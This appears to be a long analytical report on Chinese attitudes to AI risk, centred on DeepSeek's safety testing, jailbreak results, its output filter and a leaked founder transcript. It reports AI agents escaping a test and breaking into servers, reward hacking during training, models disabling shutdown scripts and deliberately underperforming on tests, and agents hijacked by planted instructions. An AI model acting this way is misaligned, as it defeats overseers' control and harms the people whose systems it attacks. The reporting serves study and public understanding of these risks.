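AP's *China's Alibaba Unveils New Powerful Chip And Ambitious AI Model Plans* (2026) contrasted the announcement with the American warnings. The contrast is real, but the launch shouldn't be read as a deliberate reply, because Alibaba holds the conference every year and must have planned the chip long before Amodei wrote his essay. Tsai told the same conference that the world needed open cooperation and practical innovation more than ever. His remark could be a mild rebuke to Amodei or a routine statement from a chairman.

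Executives had little to gain from answering the proposal. Rejecting it would have added nothing to what two ministries had already said, and accepting it was riskier, given Amodei's stand on chips. Dismissing the danger might also have looked careless in the week that the third national framework described AI systems evading human control. Saying nothing was the safest choice, whatever an executive believed. The episode is therefore weak evidence about their beliefs, though it suggests that few of them wanted to risk their political standing over the subject.

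### Western warnings in the Chinese media

Chinese journalists and bloggers provide the strongest evidence that AI risk itself is not a forbidden topic. Duff (2026), in *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, studied 61 mainland sources that discussed four American texts predicting superintelligence within a few years: Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues' *Superintelligence Strategy*, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues' *AI 2027*, and Amodei's earlier essay *The Adolescence of Technology*.

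Duff found that 85% of the sources presented the texts without taking a position on them. The essays themselves seemed freely accessible in China. *AI 2027* and Amodei's essay each drew more than 20 articles and, Duff estimated, probably over a million readers. One user of the question-and-answer site Zhihu compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner in the back of a car whose front had already gone over a cliff.

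Chinese writers cut political content. Only 43% of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it is central to all four texts. For *The Adolescence of Technology*, the share was 18%. One translation replaced "CCP", the Chinese Communist Party, with "large state entities". The financial news site Wallstreetcn translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but dropped the paragraph that singled out the Party as a threat. Duff thinks the writers and editors probably made these cuts themselves, because the originals were available and some sources did discuss China openly. Some may also have found technology more interesting than geopolitics. But the cuts look like a fairly clear case of self-censorship, and they did not remove the passages about human extinction.

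Amodei's September essay put this openness under more strain, because the authorities soon attacked it. Chinese outlets covered the danger in detail all the same:

- Wallstreetcn's *AI三大死敌罕见联手* (2026) explained recursive self-improvement and reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing a mass extinction this decade above 10%.
- Long Yue, in *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*, summarised a television interview that began with the question of whether AI could soon kill us all. The article included Amodei's warning that people might be unable to switch off a sufficiently powerful model.
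- Huxiu's *三巨头罕见停战，人类距离AI失控还有多远* (2026) described how about 700 OpenAI agents had escaped from a test in July and broken into 41 servers belonging to Hugging Face. It also gave Amodei's estimate of the chance of a very bad outcome, as high as 25%.
- The Paper's *三巨头齐踩刹车，AI扩张会减速吗* (2026) covered a former Anthropic employee's warning of "AI doomsday risk" as well as the slowdown proposal. The Paper is a state media outlet.

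Huxiu and The Paper published on 15 September, the day after the foreign ministry complained of fear-mongering, so their editors did not take the complaint as an order to stop reporting such fears.

The opinion columns were more political than the coverage Duff had studied. Hu Xijin, the nationalist commentator and former editor of the Global Times, accepted that the danger was real and growing. He mentioned acquaintances who installed OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, only on a separate computer because they feared what it might do with their bank passwords. But Hu (2026), in *胡锡进：阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼*, called the slowdown a cage for Chinese AI. He believed Amodei wanted both to remove an urgent risk and to hold down a competitor.

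Ai Zhi's *Anthropic为安全踩刹车* (2026) combines the same two themes. It traces the Hugging Face attack date by date, from an agent's first request for help in May to OpenAI's detailed report in August. According to its headline, the brakes slow Silicon Valley and block the road for Chinese companies. DoNews' *AI是《九阴真经》，但Dario Amodei不是王重阳* borrows a plot from a well-known martial arts novel, in which a master wins a dangerous manual and locks it away so nobody can fight over it. The columnist, She Zongming, considers the worries about superintelligence well founded, but contrasts Amodei, who runs a company that sells AI, with the master, who has everyone's respect and doesn't sell manuals.

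Scholars also discussed AI risk. Fudan University published an analysis of Anthropic's call for a global pause. The analysis explains how AI that designs its own successors could outpace existing governance, and reports that the public and the industry received the call less warmly than Anthropic had expected.

This openness counts against the simplest explanation of executives' silence, that nobody in China is allowed to talk about AI destroying humanity. It is weaker evidence of what executives can say. An executive who gives his own estimate has more to lose than a journalist who reports Hubinger's, because he is talking about a product that he sells and regulators must approve. The journalist is describing an American's fears about American models, and can blame American companies for them.

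### Why more latitude might not produce more warnings

Twelve entries, seven of them from Alibaba, can't represent an industry, so this comparison can't settle the question either way. Finding a single frank interview with Pony Ma from 2025, or evidence that Zhipu kept signing scientists' statements, would change the conclusion. A proper test would collect every public speech by the heads of a fixed list of companies from 2023 to 2026 and have readers sort them without knowing the dates. Without such a test, a small effect of the symposium could easily go unnoticed. A large effect seems unlikely, because Alibaba had the most famous guest there, yet its leaders did not mention danger even when discussing superintelligence.

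Executives may also have had few unspoken fears about AI for the symposium to draw out. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a New York Times report by Lily Kuo, finds that doomsday warnings feel remote and Western to many people in China. Kuo suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI simply by pulling the plug, shutting down the internet and detaining those responsible. An executive who shares that confidence would not warn of catastrophe even if it were safe to do so.

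Ignorance is a less convincing explanation. Nathan, the host of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, learned in July 2026 that one large Chinese technology company uses an AI agent to read American debates about AI safety and report on them every day. He also asked a professor who had published widely on AI safety whether colleagues discussed their estimates of the probability of doom over lunch or read *AI 2027*. The professor said they did neither and called *AI 2027* "too political", which fits the cuts that Duff found. The people Nathan met spoke anonymously, so nobody can check these stories, and Anthropic sponsors the podcast.

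Nathan's explanation for the missing Seoul frameworks is that Chinese companies and the government have settled on a division of labour. The state sets safety standards, and a company that published its own would be overstepping. Companies can raise their worries privately with the Cyberspace Administration, which they deal with every week and sometimes every day. This is only a guess, but it would explain why Zhipu signed statements that asked governments to act and then published no framework of its own. If it is right, greater latitude would not necessarily lead to more public warnings, because executives would still regard them as the government's job.

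## What has DeepSeek said about the risks of AI?

DeepSeek has published more about the dangers of its models than its reputation for silence suggests, but little of it came from Liang Wenfeng and almost none concerns catastrophic risk. The table lists the main occasions on which the company or its staff discussed AI's risks, or had a good opportunity to. It omits Liang's talk to investors, which leaked in 2026, and a blog post from September of that year, because their reception is a separate topic. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* analyses the talk.

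| Date | Who and where | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Liang, interview with Waves | AGI as a research goal |
| March 2024 | Chen Deli, talk at Nvidia's GTC conference | Whose values a model should follow |
| July 2024 | Liang, second interview with Waves | Chinese innovation and open source |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek, AI Safety Commitments | Testing, transparency and research on risk |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek's researchers, R1 paper in *Nature* | Harmful answers and ways round safeguards |
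| Autumn 2025 (press report) | DeepSeek, internal evaluation | Frontier risks, results unpublished |
| November 2025 | Chen Deli, World Internet Conference, Wuzhen | Jobs and social stability |
| 2026 | DeepSeek's researchers, V4 technical report | No section on safety |

### Two interviews and a talk about values

Liang gave both of his long interviews to Waves (暗涌Waves), a business publication that belongs to the news outlet 36Kr. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), the earlier of the two, is available in English translation. Asked why a hedge fund wanted to build large AI models, Liang replied that the models had no direct connection with finance, so he had set up DeepSeek as a separate company. He said his team had tried many fields before it succeeded in trading, and that AGI was probably one of the hardest things left to attempt. The question for them, he said, was how to do it. Many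 people who worry about AGI would first ask whether anyone should build it.

ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek the view from China* does not list danger among the themes of either interview. Journalists have searched the interviews for quotes since R1 came out, so an outright warning from Liang would probably be well known by now. The interviewers may not have asked about danger, though, so the lack of a well-known warning doesn't show that he thinks AI is safe.

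Chen Deli, the researcher who later became DeepSeek's public voice, came closer to discussing AI risk at GTC in 2024, when he spoke about value alignment, the effort to make a model behave according to human values. He proposed fixing a set of core values and leaving the rest to users. Under such a scheme, a model might always refuse to help plan a murder but discuss religion however each user chose.

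This is a sensible answer to the question of whose values a model should follow, which matters to a company whose models are used all over the world. But people who fear losing control of AI doubt that developers can make a model hold the values they choose, and this answer alone doesn't address that doubt. Chen was well placed to discuss it too, since he lists safety and alignment among his research interests on his personal website, with work on detecting backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) and on watermarks that identify machine-written text.

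### What DeepSeek promised in December 2024

DeepSeek signed the AI Safety Commitments, promising to attack its models in search of severe threats, a practice known as red-teaming. It also promised to be open about what its most advanced models can and cannot do, and to build an internal organisation responsible for their security. Singer found that some of the wording was identical to the Seoul commitments, and believes they directly inspired the Chinese text.

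DeepSeek did not sign in Seoul, so it has made no promise like the one there to withhold a model that proves too dangerous.

This industry alliance's work has also influenced Chinese law. Singer traces rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes to recommendations and a joint pledge that its working groups produced in 2019 and 2020. A company that expected the alliance to influence law again had a practical reason to sign, whatever its founder thought about the risks.

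The best public sign that DeepSeek kept any of these pledges came nine months later, when *Nature* published the R1 paper with a long report on the model's safety. The pledges do not appear in the paper's ethics statement, so DeepSeek may have run the tests as much for the journal as for the alliance.

### The safety tests in the *Nature* paper

Some of the testing in the expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1* took place after people had begun to download R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek's researchers took several of the scores from an independent testing site that April.

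In its ethics statement, DeepSeek writes that users can trick R1 into producing dangerous material, such as plans for making explosives, and that the model's reasoning ability makes such plans more workable. It adds that anyone who retrains the public model could damage its built-in protections. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) highlighted the company's admission that open-source sharing "introduces potential risks of misuse".

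The researchers had trained R1 to avoid such answers. They collected 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, and used these to train a separate model that scored R1's output, including the reasoning before the final answer. They used scores of this kind only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of training. They found that more steps with such scores might lead R1 to exploit the scoring model instead of improving.

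DeepSeek's official service adds a filter outside the model, which works as follows:

1. Software compares each user's message with a list of risky keywords.
2. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to DeepSeek-V3 together with eleven written standards.
3. V3 judges whether the answer breaks any of them, and the service withdraws it if necessary.

The standards forbid help with weapons, drugs and hacking. They also forbid answers that break local policies, explain how to get around network restrictions or might stir up panic, so the same filter serves public safety and political compliance. A dangerous request that contains none of the keywords would presumably never reach V3. Developers who run R1 themselves can write their own standards, which is close to the flexibility Chen had proposed.

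The filter makes a large difference to the results. The figures for the two American models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, include whatever filters their makers use. In the table, a jailbreak is a message worded to get around a model's safeguards.

| Test | R1 alone | R1 with filter | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six public safety tests (higher is safer) | 85.9% | 95.0% | 92.2% | 94.6% |
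| HarmBench, one of the six (higher is safer) | 35.0% | 89.3% | 72.7% | 83.3% |
| Safety score across 50 languages (higher is safer) | 74.2% | 85.9% | 75.2% | 88.3% |
| Unsafe answers to DeepSeek's own questions (lower is safer) | 25.2% | 8.5% | 22.0% | 10.7% |
| Unsafe answers under jailbreaks (lower is safer) | 85.9% | 4.3% | 30.4% | 26.2% |

For the tests in the last two rows, the researchers wrote 20 questions in Chinese on each of 28 topics and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. They then randomly combined questions with 2,232 jailbreak templates. A version of GPT-4o rated the answers, and its ratings matched human ones in more than 95% of sampled cases.

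The jailbreak result is the most worrying. Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers more than twice as often as any other model in the comparison, including DeepSeek's own V3. With the filter, the share of unsafe answers fell to 4.3%, mainly because the service refused 87.3% of the requests. People who download R1 don't get the filter. DeepSeek advises developers to add a similar one. A bank or a hospital probably would, but someone who wants to use R1 to help make a bomb has no reason to.

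Some of the researchers' conclusions are more favourable than their results. They write that R1 performs "exceptionally well" on questions about illegal and criminal behaviour. With the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 6.6% of these questions. Without it, R1 did so for 28.9%, the highest rate of any model they tested.

DeepSeek is more convincing about HarmBench, where it attributes much of R1's low score to the model's willingness to reproduce song lyrics, which is a copyright problem rather than a physical danger. R1's score rose from 35% to 58% when DeepSeek hid its reasoning, so the model apparently often wrote something unsafe while thinking and then left it out of the answer. Still, DeepSeek deserves credit for publishing figures that make its downloadable model look bad.

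### Dangers the researchers did not test

The tests measure whether R1 will give a harmful answer, but not how much that answer would help, for example whether someone with no training in biology would get further towards a weapon with R1 than with a search engine. The researchers had raised this concern themselves when they wrote that reasoning makes dangerous plans more workable.

They also did not test whether R1 could break into computer systems on its own, copy itself to another machine or behave differently when it noticed it was being tested. Their 28 topics include marital fidelity and school bullying, but not whether an AI would deceive its developers.

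The paper does describe one behaviour that safety researchers associate with loss of control. This is reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its trainers wanted. DeepSeek's researchers documented it in R1's training and called it a basic limit of their method, but they treat it as an obstacle to better performance. In the same discussion, they predict that machines trained this way will surpass humans at tasks whose results a program can check, without mentioning any danger in this.

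Around the time the *Nature* paper appeared, the South China Morning Post reported that DeepSeek had quietly completed a frontier risk evaluation, which tests whether an advanced model has dangerous abilities, such as aiding attacks or evading control. Chang and Hsiao write in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* that the newspaper relied on unnamed sources and could not get a comment from the company. The evaluation concerned risks to public safety and social stability. DeepSeek did not release the results, and nobody has disclosed when the evaluation took place or what it covered.

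Public safety and social stability are broad terms in China that could cover biological weapons as well as rumours and fraud. So the evaluation may have covered risks that the published tests left out, or it may have overlapped heavily with those tests. If the report is right and DeepSeek did test for dangerous abilities, its people take the subject more seriously than their public record suggests.

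Some of the missing tests exist elsewhere. Chang and Hsiao describe research by the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory that drew attention to updated versions of V3 and R1. The laboratory warned that AI systems might copy themselves to other machines without human oversight, though it did not report that any had escaped. Still, a Chinese institution was evidently able to publish such research about a national champion's models.

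### Chen Deli's warning at Wuzhen

Apart from Liang's silent appearance at the symposium, no DeepSeek representative appeared in public between January and November 2025, and the company skipped the main technology conferences, according to RTHK's *DeepSeek rep warns of huge job losses as AI improves* (2025), a Reuters story. On 7 November, DeepSeek sent Chen to the government-organised World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, where he shared the stage with the heads of five other young technology companies.

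Asked about DeepSeek's success and its open-source approach, Chen gave a forecast in three periods. DIGITIMES's *As AI advances, DeepSeek calls for moral accountability* sets it out:

- For the next three to five years, people and AI would enjoy a honeymoon. Companies should act as preachers and keep the technology open and accessible.
- In five to ten years, AI would begin to replace some jobs. Companies should warn people which ones were likely to disappear, so that workers could retrain.
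- In ten to twenty years, AI might do most human work, and society could become unstable. Companies would then have to protect people and social order. Reuters translated his word for this role as "defender".

Chen called himself "extremely positive about the technology" but pessimistic about its effect on society. He thought AI was unlikely to slow down, because everyone was trying to profit from it. He also suggested that the final measure of the AI revolution's success might be whether it could replace most human work, an outcome he had warned about and that DeepSeek was still working towards.

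This was a real warning, and it contrasted sharply with the optimistic speech about superintelligence that Eddie Wu had given at Alibaba's Apsara Conference in Hangzhou six weeks earlier. It is also some evidence that executives had latitude to discuss AI's risks after the symposium, since Chen was speaking for a company whose founder had attended. Thorbecke (2025), in *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse*, thought Chen was encroaching on a topic that Beijing had spent years trying to suppress. That seems slightly too strong, because that spring a newspaper commentary on the Politburo's study session had listed job losses among AI's risks. But Chen went further than the commentary by giving a timetable for the end of most human work.

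Chen's remarks are harder to interpret because he made them at a government conference. The organisers were unlikely to invite someone they expected to embarrass them, and officials would have welcomed the idea that companies should protect social order. Chen did not ask the state to do anything, blame any policy or propose any limit on AI, and the duties he described all fell on companies like his own.

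He may have been speaking for DeepSeek or only for himself. His website carries the line "All opinions are my own", but it also describes him as the company's public spokesperson at Wuzhen. The remarks evidently did not hurt his standing at DeepSeek, because by the spring of 2026 he was increasingly speaking for it in Liang's place.

Neither Reuters nor DIGITIMES reports Chen mentioning misuse or loss of control. According to DIGITIMES, Zhang Peng of Zhipu had gone much further the month before, in October 2025, when he signed an open letter calling for a pause in developing superintelligent systems until society reached a shared understanding of the risks. Company heads generally did not give such warnings after the symposium, so he is an important exception. But he had signed similar texts in 2024, and Zhipu apparently had nobody at the symposium, so his signature is weak evidence that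 the event emboldened anyone. It does show that the head of a leading Chinese AI company could still sign such a letter nine months after R1.

### V4 and the outside tests

DeepSeek reported less thoroughly on V4's safety than on R1's. The table of contents of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes from architecture and training to tests of Chinese writing, search, office work and programming, with no heading for safety. The researchers may have repeated the R1 safety tests on V4 without giving the results their own section. Reporting less is a step backwards, because V4 is far more capable than R1 and its weights are just as open. DeepSeek published the V4 report itself, so there were no journal reviewers to ask for more.

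DeepSeek discloses little about its training data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* scores the company zero on both naming its main public datasets and identifying the program it uses to collect web pages. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check what dangerous material its models may have learned from.

Outside researchers can attack the finished models, and have done so since early 2025. SecurityWeek reported that the network company Cisco ran an automatic jailbreaking program on 50 HarmBench prompts, and that every attempt succeeded against DeepSeek's model. The attacks succeeded 26% of the time against OpenAI's o1 and between 36% and 96% of the time against the other models, so at least one competitor's model was nearly as weak as DeepSeek's.

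*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an independent study, also found that R1 answered a substantial share of unsafe prompts. It showed that R1 can write jailbreaks for other people to use, a danger DeepSeek's own tests did not cover. These jailbreaks worked on R1 itself and on smaller models from Google and Meta. The study found some evidence that R1 was substantially less safe than V3, so training a model to reason may weaken its safeguards. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 without the filter also gave more unsafe answers than V3.

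The US government published its own test results on 30 September 2025, less than two weeks after the *Nature* paper. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covers three DeepSeek models. The most secure of them, an updated R1, answered 94% of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. The testers also ran the models as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, and planted malicious instructions for them to find. Agents built on the updated R1 were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and stole login details.

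Readers have some reason to be wary of this source, because the testers work for the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the evaluation as proof that American AI dominates. But DeepSeek had already reported unsafe answers in 85.9% of its own jailbreak tests of R1. The two teams used different questions and different versions of the model, so their figures are not directly comparable, but both found that R1's built-in safeguards mostly fail when someone tries to get round them.

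V4 does not seem to have fixed this. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that V4-Pro, the larger V4 model, refused every direct request for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism, but its safeguards failed in 98 to 100% of adversarial tests. The researchers used DeepSeek's own service for developers, so either a filter like the one that protected R1 did not cover that service, or it did not stop the attacks.

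The best reason to worry less is that DeepSeek's models are weaker than the leading American ones and can therefore do less damage. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), which covers ability and cost but not safeguards, puts V4 Pro about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own estimate was three to six months. On a set of hard hacking exercises, the testers estimated that V4 Pro could solve 32%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71%. But an eight-month lag is only temporary reassurance, and nobody can recall open weights after people have downloaded them.

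In at least one comparison, a DeepSeek model resisted jailbreaks better than a competitor. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) used language models to plan the actions of robots and similar systems, and tested them with five kinds of jailbreak. With DeepSeek's V3.2 as the planner, 41.9% of malicious instructions led to the harmful outcome, compared with 47.7% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o is an old model, though, so it sets a low standard. An added safeguard cut V3.2's figure to about 15%, which supports DeepSeek's advice that developers should not rely on the model alone.

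### Jobs, misuse and loss of control

DeepSeek's public statements suggest that it worries most about AI's effect on jobs. The public can also hold the company to what Chen said. If his timetable is right, DeepSeek should be telling people by about 2030 which jobs its models are likely to replace.

DeepSeek's researchers have been specific about misuse, though mainly in one technical supplement about one model. They gave figures for harmful answers, jailbreaks and 50 languages, and warned openly about explosives. The same information about V4 has to come from outsiders. DeepSeek may know more than it has published about dangerous abilities, such as giving real help with a biological weapon, if the South China Morning Post's sources were right and the evaluation went that far.

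DeepSeek has said almost nothing about loss of control. It signed a pledge to study "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents, and its researchers described reward hacking as an engineering problem. The national framework of September 2026 goes much further, describing models that disabled shutdown scripts and deliberately did worse in tests. Neither R1's safety report nor the list of tests in the V4 report shows whether DeepSeek has checked its own models for the same behaviour.

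## What followed when candid words from DeepSeek became public in 2026?

Two texts that DeepSeek had not prepared for the public spread widely in China in 2026. One was a transcript of Liang Wenfeng's talk to investors, leaked in July. The other was a September blog post by a DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, about losing his craft to AI. Both were franker than the company's usual statements, but only the leak seems to have disrupted DeepSeek's business.

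### How reliable the transcript is

Liang spoke to investors online on 20 May, while DeepSeek was raising its first outside money. Two months later, a 42-page PDF of the talk circulated in WeChat groups. *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”* (姚, 2026) reports that notes in the file mention an audio recording of 3 hours and 44 minutes and give 16 July as the date the text was compiled. 姚 searched Chinese and foreign websites for the recording but did not find it.

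Huxiu published the text on 23 July with a warning that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it and that Huxiu had not heard the recording. Speech-recognition software had produced the transcript and an AI had tidied it without marking who was speaking, so names and numbers could be wrong. At least one sentence seems to say the opposite of what Liang meant. He argues at length that giving his models away is a concession that pays off, yet one passage has him calling *not* giving them away a concession. In the 52 quotations from the meeting that the outlet Elsewhere (别处发生) had published the night before, giving them away is the concession.

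The substance of the leaked transcript is probably genuine. *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么* (李 and 温, 2026), in National Business Daily, reports that an institution that had invested in DeepSeek vouched for the record. DeepSeek did not answer the newspaper's questions. Weeks before the leak, a source in the South China Morning Post's *How DeepSeek's landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng's grip* had described the meeting as an online session at which Liang kept returning to AGI. The transcript is therefore a fair guide to his arguments, but it is unreliable for his exact words and figures.

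### Models that build their successors

Liang talked for about two and a half hours and then took questions for roughly one. He described AI's progress as a staircase on which each step uses the ones below it. The steps are easiest to follow in 腾讯科技's *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*, a version from Tencent's technology news service that sorts his remarks by theme:

1. Language models came first.
2. In 2025 models learned to reason in writing before they answer.
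3. In 2026 the step is agents.
4. Next should come continual learning, in which a model goes on learning over a long period, as a person does, instead of only when its developers train it.
5. A model that can do this could do everything people can, including research, and would develop its own next version.
6. Robots come last, and they would do housework and look after the old.

Most of the argument depends on the fourth step. Liang thought AI already outperformed people when given complete instructions and all the relevant background. But employers can rarely provide these, because employees learn so much on the job. If a model could spend two months learning how a company works, as a new employee does, he thought it could replace workers everywhere. He admitted that nobody had found a method that worked. DeepSeek had many promising ideas but had not yet got any of them to work.

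Liang called the fifth step a singularity but described it as a long and gradual change. In The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, an English translation of selected questions and answers, an investor asked whether this meant there was no critical point. Liang agreed, but added that progress may stop being linear once AI speeds up AI research. DeepSeek was already working towards this. Its next model was meant first to help its own staff build the one after, and second to be useful to customers.

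Liang also had a practical reason for leaving robots until last. Building them by hand would be exhausting, but if DeepSeek first developed models that improve themselves, those models could do much of the work and its staff would not need to work overtime. He saw this recursive self-improvement mainly as a way to save effort. Less than four months later, Amodei called for a slowdown because of it.

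### Nearly four hours without a word on danger

ChinaTalk's writers went through the leaked minutes and found that the dangers of AGI "never come up". The published versions support this. In the first 61 of 腾讯科技's 118 numbered remarks, which cover DeepSeek's vision, the road to AGI, its staff and its computing power, the biggest risk Liang names is that his best people might leave. The recent funding had reduced that risk because employees now held valuable share options. He also mentions risk when he explains why DeepSeek should earn a profit on its servers. He talks about control only in terms of costs. He does not mention safety tests or alignment in these remarks.

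The closest he came to discussing a safety problem was hallucination, in which a model presents false information as fact. He called it a product problem that DeepSeek would fix but did not treat as a priority.

None of the investors' 13 questions in The Low Down's translation is about safety, though several could easily have led to it. One investor asked whether a model that trains itself could go beyond everything humans know. Liang thought it could, and gave the example of AlphaGo, the Go program that played a move no human had ever seen.

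Founders are unlikely to dwell on catastrophe in an investor meeting, but salesmanship alone may not explain why Liang left it out, because he also told the investors things they did not want to hear. He warned them that DeepSeek was a long way from turning fully commercial and that any talk of product lines over the past three years would have wasted everyone's time. ChinaTalk suggests that he may worry less than others about where the race leads, since he seems to regard the pursuit of AGI as worthy in itself.

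### What Liang meant by restraint

When Liang spoke of "restraint", he meant restraint about money, not caution about AI. He argued that AI might one day account for a tenth of the economy, which is far too much for one company to keep, and that a company that tried would meet resistance from all sides. He thought taking a modest share would improve DeepSeek's chances of reaching AGI.

DeepSeek sets its prices so that a batch of hardware pays for itself in ten months. If the machines last five years, they bring in six times what they cost, which matches the sixfold profit he mentions. He thought he could double the price and sell almost as much, but he chose not to. When he cut the price of one model to a quarter of what it had been, employees cheered in the company's group chat.

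Open weights fit the same plan. Liang believed that publishing them did not hurt his income, because other firms running DeepSeek's models could not match its costs and would make no money at these prices. In 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a selection of quotations, he expects to open even his strongest model because he sees no advantage in keeping it closed. His own researchers had identified an advantage in *Nature* eight months earlier, when they warned that people could misuse an open model and remove its protections.

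### Nvidia, Huawei and "noncompliant chips"

Liang was unusually specific about hardware. According to 凤凰网科技's quotations, he said DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. He said the largest American models used about 800 billion parameters at a time, while Chinese ones used tens of billions. Training a model that big would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950s, he said, with none left for research. His estimates of China's lag ranged from six months to two years within a few sentences, though transcription software errors may explain some of the variation. He thought nearly every difference between the two countries' models resulted from computing power.

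Liang said Huawei's 950 systems could fully replace Nvidia's, but it took four Huawei chips to do the work of one Nvidia chip, and the Huawei chips came out two years later. He said he would write them off after three years instead of five because by then they would use too much electricity. He was more optimistic about software. Nvidia's great advantage has been CUDA, the software most AI developers rely on, and Liang expected people to see within a year that Chinese chips could do without it.

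The most awkward remark, reported by ChinaTalk, was Liang's explanation of why Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its 950s, fewer than it sold to the big internet companies. He said those companies needed them more because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". DeepSeek was buying from Huawei mainly to support a Chinese hardware industry.

The quotation does not specify which rules the chips broke, but the remark could have caused trouble in both Washington and Beijing. American officials had already accused DeepSeek of obtaining banned Nvidia hardware, and its founder now seemed to tell a large online audience something similar. DeepSeek, a national champion, probably also hurt its standing in Beijing by describing its Huawei purchases as a contribution to the cause.

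### The paused funding round

Within days of the leak, Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek had suspended its second funding round. *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Liang verbally told prospective backers to hold off. The round would have valued the company at roughly 480 billion yuan (about $71 billion) before the new money. Liang was frustrated that his remarks about dependence on Nvidia and China's gap with the United States had become public without his permission. According to ChinaTalk, he reportedly also postponed the plan to list DeepSeek's shares.

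So Liang himself caused the one clear setback that followed the leak. Neither account mentions an official who objected to the talk or asked for the pause. An official might have done so privately, but the simpler explanation is that Liang was angry with whoever recorded him and no longer trusted the people he was about to take money from. He also had reason to be embarrassed, since Tencent, an investor in DeepSeek, could now read that its costs for running such models were probably several times higher than his, and Zhipu that it published its models only because it had to.

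The interruption was short, and investors evidently did not hold the remarks against him. In the second week of September, DeepSeek was reportedly preparing its Shanghai listing, and a round that would value it at about 500 billion yuan, close to the July target, was under discussion (Peng, 2026, *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation*). By early October, it was raising at least $12 billion with Tencent's support (Peng, 2026, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*).

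Feng (2026) writes in *Low profile, high AI ambition* that the transcript went viral on mainland social media, where readers liked Liang's modesty and patience. Chinese news sites reprinted his views on the computing gap under their own headlines, so the censors cannot have considered the whole subject off limits.

There are some signs of caution about the sharpest parts of the transcript. 凤凰网科技 chose nine quotations on computing power and chips, including one about Liang's wish to help Huawei, but left out the one about noncompliant chips. The Low Down called the transcript "more sensitive in some areas" and said it was publishing a selection. In one exchange it translated, an investor asks how long China's shortage of computing power will last. Liang's printed answer discusses the supply of engineers and the excessive number of Chinese model companies, but not the computing shortage. He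 may have dodged the question, or somebody may have cut his reply.

### Liu Shengyu's post

Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that run a model's calculations quickly on chips. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay appeared and shortly after DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, he published reflections on his personal WeChat blog. Irene Zhang translates the main passages in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026).

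Liu loves this work but expects to lose it. He thought AI would probably write kernels as well as he could within six months or a year. To stay employed, he would have to become a sort of "mecha pilot" who steers AI agents. He had considered slacking off, or even sabotaging the training of DeepSeek's models, but thought other companies' models would then end his career in the same way. Since everyone was so set on destroying themselves, he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too".

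He saw two possible futures. One was communism, with enormous productivity and a better life for everybody. The other was the world of the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, in which a few technology companies own most resources and everyone else makes do with weak AI. After a line or so on communism, he broke off, explaining that the post might not get past the censors otherwise. The remark sounds half like a joke, but the subject that prompted it was the Party's own official goal, and he went on to write about AI and self-destruction without a similar remark.

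Liu then said he did not trust OpenAI or Anthropic to make the best AI cheap and open to everyone. He said Anthropic controlling AGI would be, "to put it dramatically", as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, and that this was why he had chosen DeepSeek and stayed there. Zhang calls the comparison abhorrent, but thinks Liu probably saw it as a fair response to what Amodei had written about China.

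Liu's post is about lost work and concentrated power, though it talks of destruction. In the translated passages, he does not suggest that AI might escape human control or kill people, so his experience is weak evidence of what would happen to a DeepSeek employee who raised those risks.

### Sympathetic coverage and a clarification

The post drew more than 100,000 views in two days, according to the Korean news site iNews24 (2026). Huxiu, 36Kr and the state-owned Yicai covered it sympathetically. The post was still online five days after publication. According to Zhang, DeepSeek had neither defended Liu nor asked him to take it down.

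Most commenters supported him. Some called Anthropic "techno-fascist", and some dismissed Amodei's talk of major AI risks as worn-out alarmism. The second group had just applauded a text about people racing to destroy themselves, so they must have objected to Amodei rather than to gloomy warnings in general.

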